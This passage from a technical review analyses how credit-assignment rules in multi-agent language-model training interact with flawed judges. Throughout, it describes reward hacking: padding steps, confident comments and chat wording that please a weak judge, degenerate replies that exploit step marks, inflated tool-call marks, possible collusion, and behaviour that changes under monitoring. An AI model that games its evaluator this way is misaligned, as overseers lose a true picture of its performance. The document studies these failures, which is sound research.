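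An agent also gets no credit for a trick that a teammate would have performed anyway. Suppose the coder adds the comment in most runs, whatever the plan contains, and a planner happens to ask for one. Under a shared reward, the request can gain credit by accident if it appears in several high-scoring runs. If the program reruns the job with a different plan and the comment still appears, the score stays the same and the request gets zero credit. Li and colleagues make this argument about idle agents, whose credit is zero whenever the team would have scored as well without them. It applies equally to an agent that duplicates a teammate's trick.

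The benefit is modest, because accidental credit also averages out under a shared reward, given enough runs. Counterfactual credit only removes the misleading signal sooner. It doesn't discourage the coder from adding the comment that raises the mark, because the coder still gets full credit for it.

Tricks that need two agents are harder to find than tricks one agent can do alone. Suppose the judge adds 0.3 when a plan contains a checklist and the program ticks off every item, whether or not the code does what the list requires. The planner gets no bonus for a checklist the coder ignores, and the coder has nothing to tick off without one, so a team that does neither cannot get the bonus by changing only one agent. Tumer and Wolpert acknowledge that when every agent makes its best move given what the others do, the score may still be below what a joint change could achieve. An honest team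 can therefore miss some good joint strategies, but it can also miss some joint loopholes.

Communication weakens this barrier. In C3, the coder reads each alternative plan and can respond to it. If the coder ticks off the checklist in half of its replies, a plan with a checklist scores 0.15 more on average than one without, so the planner gets credit for including one. Reinforcing the planner then gives the coder more checklists to tick off, so each agent's habit increases the reward for the other's.

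Once both agents have learned the trick, difference rewards count its gain twice. Removing either agent's part loses the whole 0.3, so each agent receives 0.3, a total of 0.6 for a gain of 0.3. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this double counting. It is the average amount an agent adds when it joins the team, taken over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. If the planner joins first, it adds nothing and the coder adds 0.3. If the coder joins first, the amounts are reversed. Each agent's average is 0.15, so the two shares add up to the gain.

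Chen and colleagues cite SHARP, a 2026 method that uses Shapley values to assign credit to language-model agents. Calculating these values exactly requires a score for every possible subset of the team, or 1,024 scores for ten agents. Dividing credit more fairly also does not correct the evaluator. Because Shapley values are additive, an agent's share of the judge's score is its share of true performance plus its share of the judge's error. In the checklist example, both agents still gain from the trick.

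### How widely the scores spread

Noise is one obstacle to fast learning, and a lack of contrast between scores is another. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this in single models trained against a reward model. Their measure, reward variance, is the variance of the scores over the outputs a model is likely to produce for a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise an average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

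(average reward variance at the start of training)^(−1/3)

with other factors, such as output length, held constant. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time. The result applies to true performance as well as the proxy score, so a judge that gives nearly everything the same mark is slow to teach either the task or the tricks.

Reward variance is different from the noise that sharper credit reduces. Razin and colleagues make this distinction, and their proof assumes exact updates, with no sampling noise. Learning would therefore be slow even with perfectly precise credit if the judge gave different outputs nearly the same score. The proof gives only a minimum time, so high variance does not guarantee fast learning.

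In their main experiment, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model against several reward models and used a stronger reward model to measure true performance. After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in proxy score and at 0.83 with the gain in true performance. One reward model ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them similar scores. Its reward variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for five less accurate models, and training against it improved true performance more slowly than training against any of those five.

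For the first couple of passes, training on one of the inaccurate proxies even worked better than training directly on the true reward, which had a variance of 0.26. With longer training, true performance under the proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. In a test with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in proxy score, but it was too inaccurate to bring a matching improvement in true performance.

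A loophole can produce differences in score where honest work produces none. Suppose the judge gives every honest program 0.6, however well it runs, while one attempt in ten includes a confident comment and gets 0.9. The comment then accounts for all the variance in scores, so the team has nothing else to learn from. Counterfactual credit would identify the comment faster, but it could not make the judge reward better code.

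This problem may be common in C3's comparisons, because the alternatives all come from the same model at the same point in a job. If they are nearly equal in quality, small errors by the judge can decide which one earns credit. Razin and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on other models' answers can be misleading. One of their reward models ranked 76% of pairs correctly in a standard dataset, but only 59% of pairs written by the model it was about to train. Reward models with this weakness trained models poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. For a team with sharper credit, the relevant test is whether the judge can rank alternative messages from the team's own agents.

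### Credit from deleting an agent

Some methods compare the team with a smaller team instead of trying alternative messages. Li and colleagues' method, CCPO, credits an agent with

credit = score of the full team − score with the agent removed

They tested it on pairs in which a Thinker reasons about a mathematics problem and a Solver writes the answer. They calculated the Thinker's credit by having the Solver also answer the problem alone. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so the Solver learns from a mixture of the team's score and its solo score.

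With GRPO, CCPO raised accuracy on MATH500 by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points compared with a shared reward, across four base models. Results elsewhere were mixed. On AMC23, another set of competition problems, CCPO raised one model's accuracy from 42.5% to 52.5% and lowered another's from 57.5% to 45.0%. CCPO also needed extra calls to the answer checker, so the two methods did not use the same amount of computation.

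Deleting an agent changes what its teammates read, which adds an offset to the credit. Suppose the four plans in the earlier table lead to marks of 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, while a blank plan confuses the coder and leads to 0.1. Every plan then earns positive raw credit, including the one that misreads the request. The ranking is still correct, because the offset is the same for all four. The offset becomes a problem when a training program compares the planner's credit with another agent's, because each agent has its own offset.

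This is compatible with Li and colleagues' proof that removing an agent does not bias the average update. A constant added to every alternative cancels in that average, although it can add noise when there are few samples. CCPO also normalises its credits before using them. Chen and colleagues object to the credit itself as a measure of what a message was worth.

They measured the offset on 150 mathematics questions, using a team with a Reasoner, an Actor and a Verifier. For each question, they compared the team's average score with its average score when the Reasoner's message was blank. In the 52 cases where the Reasoner strongly influenced the answer and its alternatives differed in value, the average offset was only +0.02 because positive and negative offsets largely cancelled. The average size of the offset, ignoring sign, was 0.20. Some of that size is probably sampling noise, since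 each estimate used few runs. Replacing the blank with a neutral placeholder message made no detectable difference.

A flawed judge could make the offset more harmful. If it heavily penalises a job for a missing plan, any plan earns credit just for being there, and the planner could look valuable even if its plans never improve the code. C3 avoids this error because it compares plans only with other plans.

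### Why precision fades in longer teams

C3 becomes less reliable in longer chains. Chen and colleagues tested this by splitting the reruns of each alternative into two halves, ranking the alternatives using each half, and correlating the two rankings. They used four alternatives with four reruns each, and looked only at the first decision in each workflow.

| Workflow | Variance between alternatives | Noise variance | Reliability |
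|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, one turn each | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.28 |
| Chain of three agents | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| Chain of five agents | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| Chain of ten agents | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

The noise roughly doubles from the shortest chain to the longest, but the variance between alternatives falls by a factor of about 25. The ten-agent chain opens with a Reader that restates the problem, and nine agents then work on the answer. One restatement is usually about as good as another, so there is little to rank. Reliability depends on more than the number of decisions. Two agents with two turns each make four decisions, but their reliability is much higher than that of the three-agent chain.

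More reruns could compensate, but with these variances the first decision of the ten-agent chain would need roughly 200 reruns of each alternative, instead of four, to match the two-agent team's reliability. With a realistic number of reruns, credit for the Reader would be close to random, and it would be hard for training to find either better restatements or small loopholes at that decision.

These figures come from tasks with an exact answer checker, and they do not cover later decisions in the chain. If a judge read the whole transcript and gave higher scores to confident restatements, the Reader's choice of words could affect the score without passing through the other nine agents. The alternatives would then differ more in score, and C3 would rank them more reliably. In a long chain of agents, this loophole could be easier to find than an improvement in the Reader's real work, because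 the improvement affects the score only if it carries through nine more steps.

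## Controlled experiment: three ways to divide a weak judge's reward

In theory, sharper credit could either speed up gaming or slow it down. *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor* (Park, 2026) tests this by training teams of agents against a weak judge and changing only the rule that divides the judge's reward. The paper is a Stanford student's course project and has not been peer-reviewed.

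Park expected counterfactual credit to follow real progress more closely than the other rules. He also expected per-agent grades to widen the over-reward gap, because every agent would have its own flawed score to exploit. The results fit the first prediction but not the second, and the cause is uncertain because of how the experiment applied the credit.

### How the experiment worked

Three agents take turns in a shared chat to solve a programming problem. They stop when one of them submits a final answer or after eight turns in total. Each agent is the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct plus its own small set of trainable weights. The agents are told in their instructions that the chat is private, but a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, reads the whole chat and the submitted code and gives a mark between 0 and 1. This judge does not change during training and is never shown the unit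 tests. A separate program runs the tests and logs the results, which are not used in training.

The teams trained with GRPO on 200 short Python exercises from the MBPP collection, making four attempts at each. Park trained each kind of team five times, using a different random seed and 240 steps each time. He tested the teams after steps 120 and 240 on 50 problems from HumanEval+, another Python collection. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of a problem's tests. A single agent trained against the same judge served as a comparison.

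The shared reward and the per-agent grades both come directly from the judge. For counterfactual credit, the training program resamples one agent's contribution, gets a new score from the judge, and subtracts it from the original score.

Park calls the counterfactual rule COMA, but it uses a new mark from the judge instead of the trained critic's predictions used in the 2018 method. Park also keeps the other agents' messages fixed, whereas C3 lets the rest of the team respond to the new message. Park's judge may therefore read a reply to a message that is no longer in the chat.

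### Results on the held-out problems

The figures below are averages after 240 steps, with standard errors across the five seeds.

| Training | True pass rate | Judge's mark | Over-reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 0.58 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Team, shared reward | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Team, counterfactual credit | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |
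| Team, per-agent grades | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |

The teams with counterfactual credit solved the most problems of the three kinds of team and got the lowest marks. Their gap was 0.22 smaller than under the shared reward. If the seeds are independent, that difference has a standard error of about 0.09, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but not a negligible one with five runs on each side. The difference in pass rates, 0.10, is only about 1.5 standard errors. All the runs used the same 50 problems, so these standard errors do not include variation from Park's choice of problems.

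The gap was 0.25 with both per-agent grades and the shared reward, and the pass rates and marks were nearly the same. This comparison does not support Park's conclusion that per-agent grades widen the gap. The gap with per-agent grades was 0.09 larger than the single agent's, which is about one standard error. Results varied less between seeds with per-agent grades than with the shared reward.

Between steps 120 and 240, the gap fell from 0.10 to 0.03 under counterfactual credit and from 0.31 to 0.25 under per-agent grades. The difference between the two rules therefore grew only from 0.21 to 0.22, although he reports that the effect grew with training.

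Under counterfactual credit, the held-out pass rate stayed at 0.60 over this period, so the gap shrank because the judge's mark fell from about 0.70 to 0.63. This is odd, since the training is meant to raise the mark. On the training problems, the true pass rate did rise over the whole run, by 0.13 under counterfactual credit and 0.15 under the shared reward. None of the rules raised the held-out pass rate in the second half of training.

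### What the judge paid for

Park pooled all 1,000 held-out programs from the final evaluation. The judge gave failing programs an average mark of 0.61 and passing programs an average of 0.73. Of all the programs, 40.5% failed but got a mark of at least 0.5, and 1.3% passed but got a mark below 0.5. About half the programs failed, so roughly four in five failing programs got at least 0.5.

One of them counted how often a short string occurs in a longer one, using a built-in Python function that skips overlapping matches, so it finds "aa" twice in "aaaa" instead of three times. The judge gave this program 0.8, and gave 0.9 to a malformed one-line program for a problem about nested parentheses. It also gave 0.8 to code that failed every test, and praised the team's "discussion and peer review" in its explanation. A team can therefore gain marks from how its chat reads as well as from how its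 code looks.

The judge's leniency also complicates the over-reward gap as a measure of gaming. Suppose the judge always gave 0.61 to a failing program and 0.73 to a passing one, whatever the agents wrote. A team that passed a share *p* of the problems would then have a gap of

0.61 × (1 − *p*) − 0.27 × *p* = 0.61 − 0.88*p*

The gap would be 0.17 at a pass rate of 0.50 and 0.08 at 0.60. So 0.09 of the 0.22 difference between the shared reward and counterfactual credit would appear even if neither team had learned to please the judge. The other 0.13 is better evidence of a difference in gaming, because it comes from marks that were higher than this formula predicts under the shared reward and lower under counterfactual credit.

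For the same reason, the gap can be near zero even when the judge and the tests disagree. With these fixed marks, the gap would be zero at a pass rate of about 0.69. The judge would still give every failing program too high a mark, but the averages would match because it also gives correct programs less than 1.

### Free-riding, holding back and telltale text

Park ran three further checks on the trained teams. To test for free-riding, he replaced one trained agent with the untrained model and measured how the judge's mark changed. The average change was at most 0.03 for each kind of team, so no team relied heavily on a single trained agent. But the same result would appear if training had hardly changed the agents' effect on the mark.

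With a single agent, the swap leaves an untrained model working alone, which is the closest the paper comes to an untrained baseline. The mark changed by 0.16, but the direction is unclear because the caption to Park's results implies that the untrained model got the higher mark, while the main text gives the opposite sign.

Park checked whether agents were holding back by comparing what an agent contributed alone with what it contributed in a team. The differences ranged from 0.26 to 0.43 for the teams, and he found no clear pattern of agents doing less than they could. These figures are hard to interpret as effort, because the single agent scored 0.33 even though it has no team to hold back from.

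The third check used a simple text classifier that gives more weight to words that are frequent in one transcript and rare in others. It predicted from the chat alone whether a run was in the half with larger gaps, and was right 67% to 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Park calls this a collusion probe, but the classifier did best on the single agent, where collusion is impossible. Because the judge scored passing and failing programs so similarly, a run's gap depends mostly on whether the program failed. The classifier may therefore have detected hard problems or broken code instead of tricks aimed at the judge.

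Park also tested whether agents behaved differently when told that the chat was monitored. A difference looked clear after 120 steps but not after 240 steps with more seeds, and he reports the result as inconclusive.

### How the credit enters the update

A bigger difficulty lies in the training formula. In C3, counterfactual credit is itself the advantage. In Park's formula it multiplies the team's advantage:

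weight of an agent's update = the agent's credit × the team's advantage

Suppose one attempt gets a mark of 0.9 and an advantage of +1, and another gets a mark of 0.7 and an advantage of −1. An agent's message might have raised or lowered either mark by 0.1.

| Team's mark | Advantage | Effect of the message | Weight under shared reward | Weight under counterfactual credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
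| 0.9 | +1 | Raised the mark by 0.1 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| 0.9 | +1 | Lowered the mark by 0.1 | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| 0.7 | −1 | Raised the mark by 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| 0.7 | −1 | Lowered the mark by 0.1 | −0.7 | +0.1 |

The weights under counterfactual credit are seven to nine times smaller in this example. They would often be small in practice too, since the credit is the difference between two marks from a judge that gives most programs similar marks. The smaller gap could therefore result from smaller updates. This depends on the optimiser, the part of the training code that turns weights into parameter changes. A common one, AdamW, divides each update by its recent typical size, which would cancel a uniform reduction. Park does not name his optimiser.

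The signs are a problem with any optimiser. In the last row, a message that made a poor attempt worse gets a positive weight, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. In the row above it, training discourages a message that helped.

A simple model shows what this does on average. Suppose the team's mark is the sum of a message's effect, *a*, and everything else, *b*. The credit is *a* minus the effect of the redrawn message. The advantage is proportional to how far *a* and *b* together lie above their averages. Averaged over the redrawn message and over *b*, the product is proportional to

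(*a* − average *a*)²

A very harmful message then gets as much reinforcement as a very helpful one. Training raises the mark only if helpful messages are further from the average than harmful ones. When marks already average 0.6 or 0.7 and cannot exceed 1, they have more room to fall than to rise. This could explain why the judge's mark fell under counterfactual credit, although it doesn't easily explain the better pass rate on the training problems.

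Park does not discuss this consequence, and his code may differ from the formula in the paper. Like Li and colleagues, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* that subtracting a quantity unaffected by the agent's own output keeps the average update correct. Multiplying the result by the team's advantage, as Park's formula does, breaks that guarantee, so the experiment does not cleanly test the counterfactual credit that the theory describes.

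### Safer credit or weaker training

Even with a standard formula, the comparison would need results from an untrained team, which Park does not report. The published results are therefore compatible with two cases. If an untrained team passed 60% of the held-out problems with an average mark of 0.63, counterfactual training did not improve performance on them, and its low gap is the gap every team started with. If an untrained team passed 45% with an average mark of 0.70, counterfactual training improved the team and reduced the judge's error.

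Park doesn't report KL divergence either, so readers can't tell how far each rule moved the agents from where they started. A flawed evaluator does less harm early in training, so a rule that moves the agents more slowly would look safer after the same number of steps. Credit rules can differ greatly in how fast they move the agents. In the long-message training runs by Chen and colleagues, KL divergence rose sharply late in training under the group-normalised shared score, and the agents' messages eventually ran to the length limit.

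Ben-Gal and Tong show how much the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, can change such a comparison. They trained teams of nine agents on school mathematics problems. Every agent answered, the program picked one answer at random, and only that answer earned a reward. Three agents stayed untrained. The other six were split into two groups of three identical copies, and each copy in a group learned from a different credit signal. One copy learned from the shared reward, and another from an estimate of how much the reward would have changed without its answer. The table gives the average change in accuracy compared with an untrained agent, and the number of copies whose accuracy fell by more than 5 percentage points.

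| Learning rate | Shared reward | Sharper credit | Collapsed, shared reward | Collapsed, sharper credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.003 | +0.046 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.00001 | +0.028 | +0.049 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.00002 | −0.117 | +0.083 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.00004 | −0.452 | −0.075 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| 0.00008 | −0.584 | −0.497 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

At a learning rate of 0.00001, sharper credit is ahead of the shared reward by 0.02. At twice that rate it is ahead by 0.20, mostly because the shared reward has begun to damage the agents. When each signal has its own best learning rate, the lead is 0.055, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.200. Park used the same settings for all his teams, so his result could also depend on how well those settings suited each rule.

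These runs evaluated the final answer with an exact check, so the agents had no flawed judge to game. The runs show that a shared reward can lower true performance through noisy updates alone. Noisy updates could also explain some of the difference in pass rates that Park attributes to gaming.

Sharper credit does not always reduce noise, either. With three agents, Ben-Gal and Tong found no reliable difference in accuracy between signals. One of their signals had 27% less noise than the shared reward under their own update rule, but nearly twice as much when they added GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Park's teams also had three agents and trained with GRPO.

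### Other comparisons of credit rules

No other published experiment appears to vary the credit rule for a team of language-model agents to measure gaming of a flawed judge. Methods that could support such an experiment are recent. Zhang's May 2026 survey of agent teams included only one method, C3, that estimates counterfactual credit for individual messages.

The closest study, *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera, 2026), trained a team of four agents to write reports on chest X-rays. Three agents describe the left, right and central parts of the image, and the fourth combines their descriptions into a report. The reward adds together three automatic scores that compare this report with a radiologist's. They measure agreement on the diagnoses, agreement on the findings and how they relate (RadGraph), and overlap in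 wording. The study also measured a GREEN score, in which a language model grades clinical correctness. GREEN was not part of the reward, so it can serve as an imperfect stand-in for true performance.

The experiment compared a shared reward with a counterfactual one. The counterfactual reward credits a regional agent with the drop in reward when the final agent writes the report without that regional agent's description. The final agent kept the shared reward in both cases. The table covers two X-ray collections, MIMIC-CXR and IU X-ray, but the teams trained only on MIMIC-CXR.

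| Model | RadGraph, MIMIC-CXR | GREEN, MIMIC-CXR | RadGraph, IU X-ray | GREEN, IU X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained single model | 0.209 | 0.388 | 0.265 | 0.653 |
| Trained single model | 0.299 | 0.377 | 0.358 | 0.629 |
| Untrained team | 0.106 | 0.344 | 0.141 | 0.649 |
| Team, counterfactual credit | 0.292 | 0.369 | 0.349 | 0.614 |
| Team, shared reward | 0.316 | 0.398 | 0.365 | 0.659 |

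On the IU X-ray collection, training with counterfactual credit more than doubled the rewarded RadGraph score but lowered the unrewarded GREEN score from 0.649 to 0.614. The shared reward raised both. This is the reverse of Park's result. Gaming would produce a rising rewarded score and a falling unrewarded one, but the trained single model shows the same pattern, so the pattern does not require counterfactual credit. Baba and colleagues give no error bars for these scores. On MIMIC-CXR, both counterfactual credit and the shared reward improved the team's GREEN score.

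They blame the weaker results on deleting descriptions, which puts the final agent in a situation that never occurs in normal use. Chen and colleagues object to removing agents for the same reason. The comparison does not show that sharper credit leads agents to find loopholes faster, because the counterfactual team also did worse on the scores it trained on.

Where the reward is reliable, sharper credit sometimes helps and sometimes makes no clear difference. *COSAC* (2026) tested teams that answer science questions one agent after another. When the reward required the agents to agree on the correct answer, per-agent credit reached a final reward of 0.910, compared with 0.838 for a shared score. When agents were rewarded for individual correctness, the shared score had the higher final average, though the error bars overlapped.

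Single-agent studies suggest that how credit is assigned can matter when the evaluator is flawed. In *Stop Summation* (2025), training on the sum of step scores pushed a model toward writing thoughts instead of solutions. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a judge's step scores rose while the reward for the finished task fell. Both cases use step scores, which change what the evaluator rewards as well as how credit is divided.

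### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better test would start by measuring the untrained team's true pass rate and the mark the judge gives it. It would then train teams under the shared reward and under counterfactual credit, using the credit itself as the advantage. It would try several learning rates for each rule, because one rate may suit one rule and not the other.

Another group of teams could train on counterfactual credits shuffled at random between messages. Shuffling keeps the size of the credits but removes the information in them. If these teams also ended with a small gap, the size of the updates would be the likely reason.

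Researchers would record true performance, the judge's mark and each agent's KL divergence at many points during training, on far more than 50 problems. They could then compare teams at the same mark instead of the same training step. If counterfactual credit gave higher true performance at every mark, it would be reducing how much the team games the judge. If the curves coincided, the credit rules would differ only in how fast teams move along the same curve. Lower true performance at the same mark would mean that sharper credit leads agents to exploit the judge's flaws more.

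The warning of March 2026 was about which rule leads teams to a loophole sooner, and matching teams by mark would not show this. To measure it, researchers could plant a flaw of known size in the judge, such as a bonus of 0.1 for a confident comment, and count the problems each team works through before it uses the comment regularly. Repeating this with a bonus of 0.3 would test whether noise in the shared reward hides only small loopholes. Training other teams on the real unit tests would show how much of any advantage comes from learning programming faster.

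## Controlled experiments: grading each step or each agent

Unlike counterfactual credit, a grade for each step adds a new proxy score, and an agent can raise it without raising the final score.

Suppose the designers of the planner and coder replace the weak judge with a sound set of tests. A plan step that changes nothing then earns no counterfactual credit, because the program passes the same tests without it. But if a judge also marks each step of the plan, the planner can earn more by adding a useless step that reads well. The combined score from the tests and the step marks can therefore be hackable even though the tests alone were not.

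### Why adding up marks rewards padding

Suppose a judge gives 0.8 to each difficult step of a solution and 0.9 to each easy one, such as restating the problem. A real solution needs three difficult steps.

| Solution | Sum of marks | Average mark | Lowest mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hard steps | 2.4 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| Three hard steps and ten easy ones | 11.4 | 0.88 | 0.8 |
| Ten easy steps | 9.0 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
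| One easy step | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

When the marks for each step are summed, ten easy steps that solve nothing score almost four times as high as the real solution. Averaging the marks reduces the gain from padding, but adding ten easy steps to a real solution still raises its average from 0.80 to 0.88. When the lowest mark is used as the score, the extra steps don't raise it.

However, scoring by the lowest mark still favours an agent that leaves out the hard steps. A single restatement of the problem scores 0.9, higher than the real solution's 0.8.

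### Training on the sum and on the lowest mark

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues compared the two rules in *Stop Summation*. They trained a process reward model, a neural network that scores each step of a solution, on solutions whose individual steps people had labelled right or wrong. They then used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 mathematics problems.

When marks are summed, a step's return is its own mark plus all later ones. The proposed method, PURE, instead gives every step up to and including the worst one the worst mark as its return, and gives later steps zero. For marks of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, the summed returns are 2.0, 1.1 and 0.8, while PURE's are 0.3, 0.3 and 0. The code approximates this by giving low marks much more weight than high ones.

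The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The trained models are the best saved versions, except for the summed runs.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 39.5% |
| Summed step marks, after 80 steps | about 30% |
| Lowest step mark | 49.3% |
| Check of the final answer only | 48.3% |
| Lowest step mark, plus answer checks on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

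Training with summed marks collapsed at step 25, with or without answer checks on a tenth of the problems. The process reward model gave high marks to thinking about the problem and low marks to mistakes in the solution. Summing these marks made thinking more likely and attempts at a solution less likely, until the model stopped solving problems. In the same situation, PURE made every step of a wrong solution less likely, with the largest reduction at the first error.

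Taking the lowest mark delayed gaming but did not prevent it. Around training step 270, the step marks kept rising while answer accuracy fell sharply. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model reads from left to right, so its mark for a harmless opening cannot reflect the missing solution. This is an extreme case of the last row of the padding table. Cheng and colleagues saw this kind of gaming in every run that relied only on step marks.

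Step marks also made training faster. Runs that used them reached a given accuracy on MATH500 in about 30% of the training steps needed with the answer check alone. However, step marks introduced a loophole that the answer check did not have.

The best run's lead over step marks alone is less secure, because almost all of it comes from AMC23, where the best run scored 82.5% against 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, it averaged 46.0% against 45.4%. The clearer benefit of the extra answer checks was stable training.

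Answer checks can also be exploited. In a run that combined them with doubled step marks, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving these solutions no reward hardly helped, because the model produced forms of repetition that the detector missed.

### Limits on the marks

Designers can also cap the credit for any one step. *STAMP* (2026) does this for agents that search for information. It uses a language model to check whether the documents the agents cite support their claims. Raising the cap from 0.10 to 0.15 lowered scores on all three test sets, in one case from 36.3 to 27.7. Lowering it to 0.05 also hurt performance. *STAMP* attributes the drop at the higher cap to too much credit falling on a few steps, but it did not measure gaming.

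The checking model agreed with people on 96% to 97% of its judgements in 200 sampled runs. Those runs came from the model before reinforcement learning, when it had not yet been able to learn the checker's mistakes. The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of the checker's accuracy later in training.

Another proposal, in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), divides a single team score between 0 and 1 among agents and messages. Extra messages cannot increase the total, although an agent might still use them to claim a larger share.

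### An AI coach for every action

Training a team with separate grades raises another problem, even if every grade is accurate. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that when a program selects one agent's answer for the team, rewarding only that agent gives it the wrong goal. If its answer scores 0.7 and replaces a teammate's answer that scores 0.6, the agent receives a reward of 0.7, but the team's score rises by only 0.1.

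*Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026) describes MAPPA, in which a large language model "coach" gives each action in a fixed sequence of agents a score from 0 to 10. The coach reads the agent's role, input and action, along with any tool output. If one agent fails because an earlier agent never saved a file, the coach can give the low score to the earlier agent. Because the coach sees error messages, it should also be harder to fool than Park's judge, which read only the chat and the code.

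An action's credit is the sum of the marks from that point on, the same form of credit that collapsed in *Stop Summation*. Agents have less room to pad here because each can take only a few turns. In the data-science team, a Data Engineer has at most three turns, a Modeler five and an Analyst two. An agent could still gain credit by making its work look careful, or by setting up later actions that the coach marks highly.

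Li, Ren and Yan trained this team on 64 tasks and tested it on six others. Four of the six required predicting a category (classification) and two required predicting a number (regression). The table gives the number of successful test runs and the coach's average marks.

| Measure | Before training | Epoch 11 | Epoch 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification successes, of 16 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Regression successes, of 8 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
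| Mark for Data Engineer | 5.43 | 5.09 | 5.60 |
| Mark for Modeler | 4.55 | 5.28 | 5.10 |
| Mark for Analyst | 5.56 | 7.24 | 7.17 |

Between epochs 11 and 21, total successes fell from 16 to 14 while the average of the three marks rose from 5.87 to 5.96. The Data Engineer's mark moved in the opposite direction to the success rate throughout. This is weak evidence of overoptimisation, because it comes from one training run, the drop is only two successes, and some decline after the peak at epoch 11 would be likely by chance alone.

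The coach gave all three agents higher marks on regression tasks than on classification tasks, and Li, Ren and Yan suspect that the agents learned to exploit this preference. The agents cannot choose their tasks, but the training method could have produced the same effect. MAPPA compares marks across the whole batch, so an extra point for every regression attempt would reinforce whatever the agents did on regression tasks and discourage what they did on classification tasks. The extra point would cancel out in GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task.

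The higher marks for regression may also have been partly deserved, because even before training the team succeeded in 62.5% of regression runs, compared with 43.8% of classification runs. To measure any bias, researchers would have to compare the coach's marks for work of equal quality on both kinds of task.

MAPPA gave better results on competition mathematics, where accuracy on 30 AIME problems rose from 49.2% to 66.7% for the best saved version of the larger of two models. All three agents in that team also wrote shorter messages, which is evidence against padding. But the experiment had no comparison team trained on a shared reward, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from grading each action.

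### Marks for using tools

SHARP, the method that assigns credit with an approximation to Shapley values, relies much less on an AI judge. In *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), a planner gives subtasks to workers that search the web or run code. Each agent's reward is

0.9 × team result + 0.9 × marginal credit + 0.1 × tool mark

The team result is 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. A worker's marginal credit is the team result minus the result when the program hides that worker's output. As in CCPO, this uses a single deletion for each worker rather than a full Shapley value. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero.

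In one example, the question was what share of the world's Jews were Ashkenazi in 1931. Using a worker's search results, the planner correctly answered 92%. With those results hidden, it guessed 85%, so the worker received a credit of 1.

The tool mark is easier to inflate because it measures whether tool calls are valid, and a valid call need not be useful. An agent that makes no calls gets zero, so it can raise its reward by running a pointless search. The paper's main formula averages the marks over an agent's calls, which limits this reward to 0.1 if a valid call scores 1. The pseudocode adds them up instead. If the training program followed the pseudocode, ten pointless but valid calls would add 1.0 to the reward, more than the 0.9 for a correct team result.

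The planner could also gain by depending on its workers more than it needs to. It gets no marginal credit if it can answer a question alone, because hiding a worker's output changes nothing, but it earns credit for the same correct answer if it leaves an essential fact to a worker.

On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, SHARP scored 50.76, compared with 47.00 for the strongest rival team, which used a shared reward. Giving marginal credit only to the planner gave a score of 47.60, and giving it only to the workers gave 48.00. These comparisons removed marginal credit but not the tool mark, so they do not show whether the tool mark helped or encouraged unnecessary tool calls.

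Some indirect evidence points against padding. As more workers received marginal credit during training, the finished team's token use fell from about 9,100 per question to 8,300. The share of worker calls that harmed the answer also fell, from 5.48% to 4.40%, although more than four-fifths of calls still made no difference. None of these figures measures whether agents inflated their tool marks.

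### Agents that grade themselves and each other

Li, Tian and colleagues also propose SEPO, in which the Thinker and the Solver each grade their own work and their partner's. An external check gives the final answer +1 or −1. The reward is then

correct answer: 1 + 0.2 × bonus

wrong answer: −1 − 0.2 × bonus

The bonus comes from the agents' grades, so either agent could inflate its own grade, or the two could learn to praise each other. If the bonus stays between −1 and 1, a correct answer earns at least 0.8 and a wrong one at most −0.8, so inflated grades cannot make a wrong answer earn more than a correct one.

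Subtracting the bonus for wrong answers may also discourage agents from inflating their own grades. If higher grades raise the bonus whether or not the answer is correct, an agent that overrates itself gains when the team is right and loses when it is wrong. For a team that is right with probability *p*, raising the bonus by 1 changes the agent's expected reward by 0.2 × (2*p* − 1), which is 0.1 at *p* = 0.75 and positive only if the team is right more than half the time.

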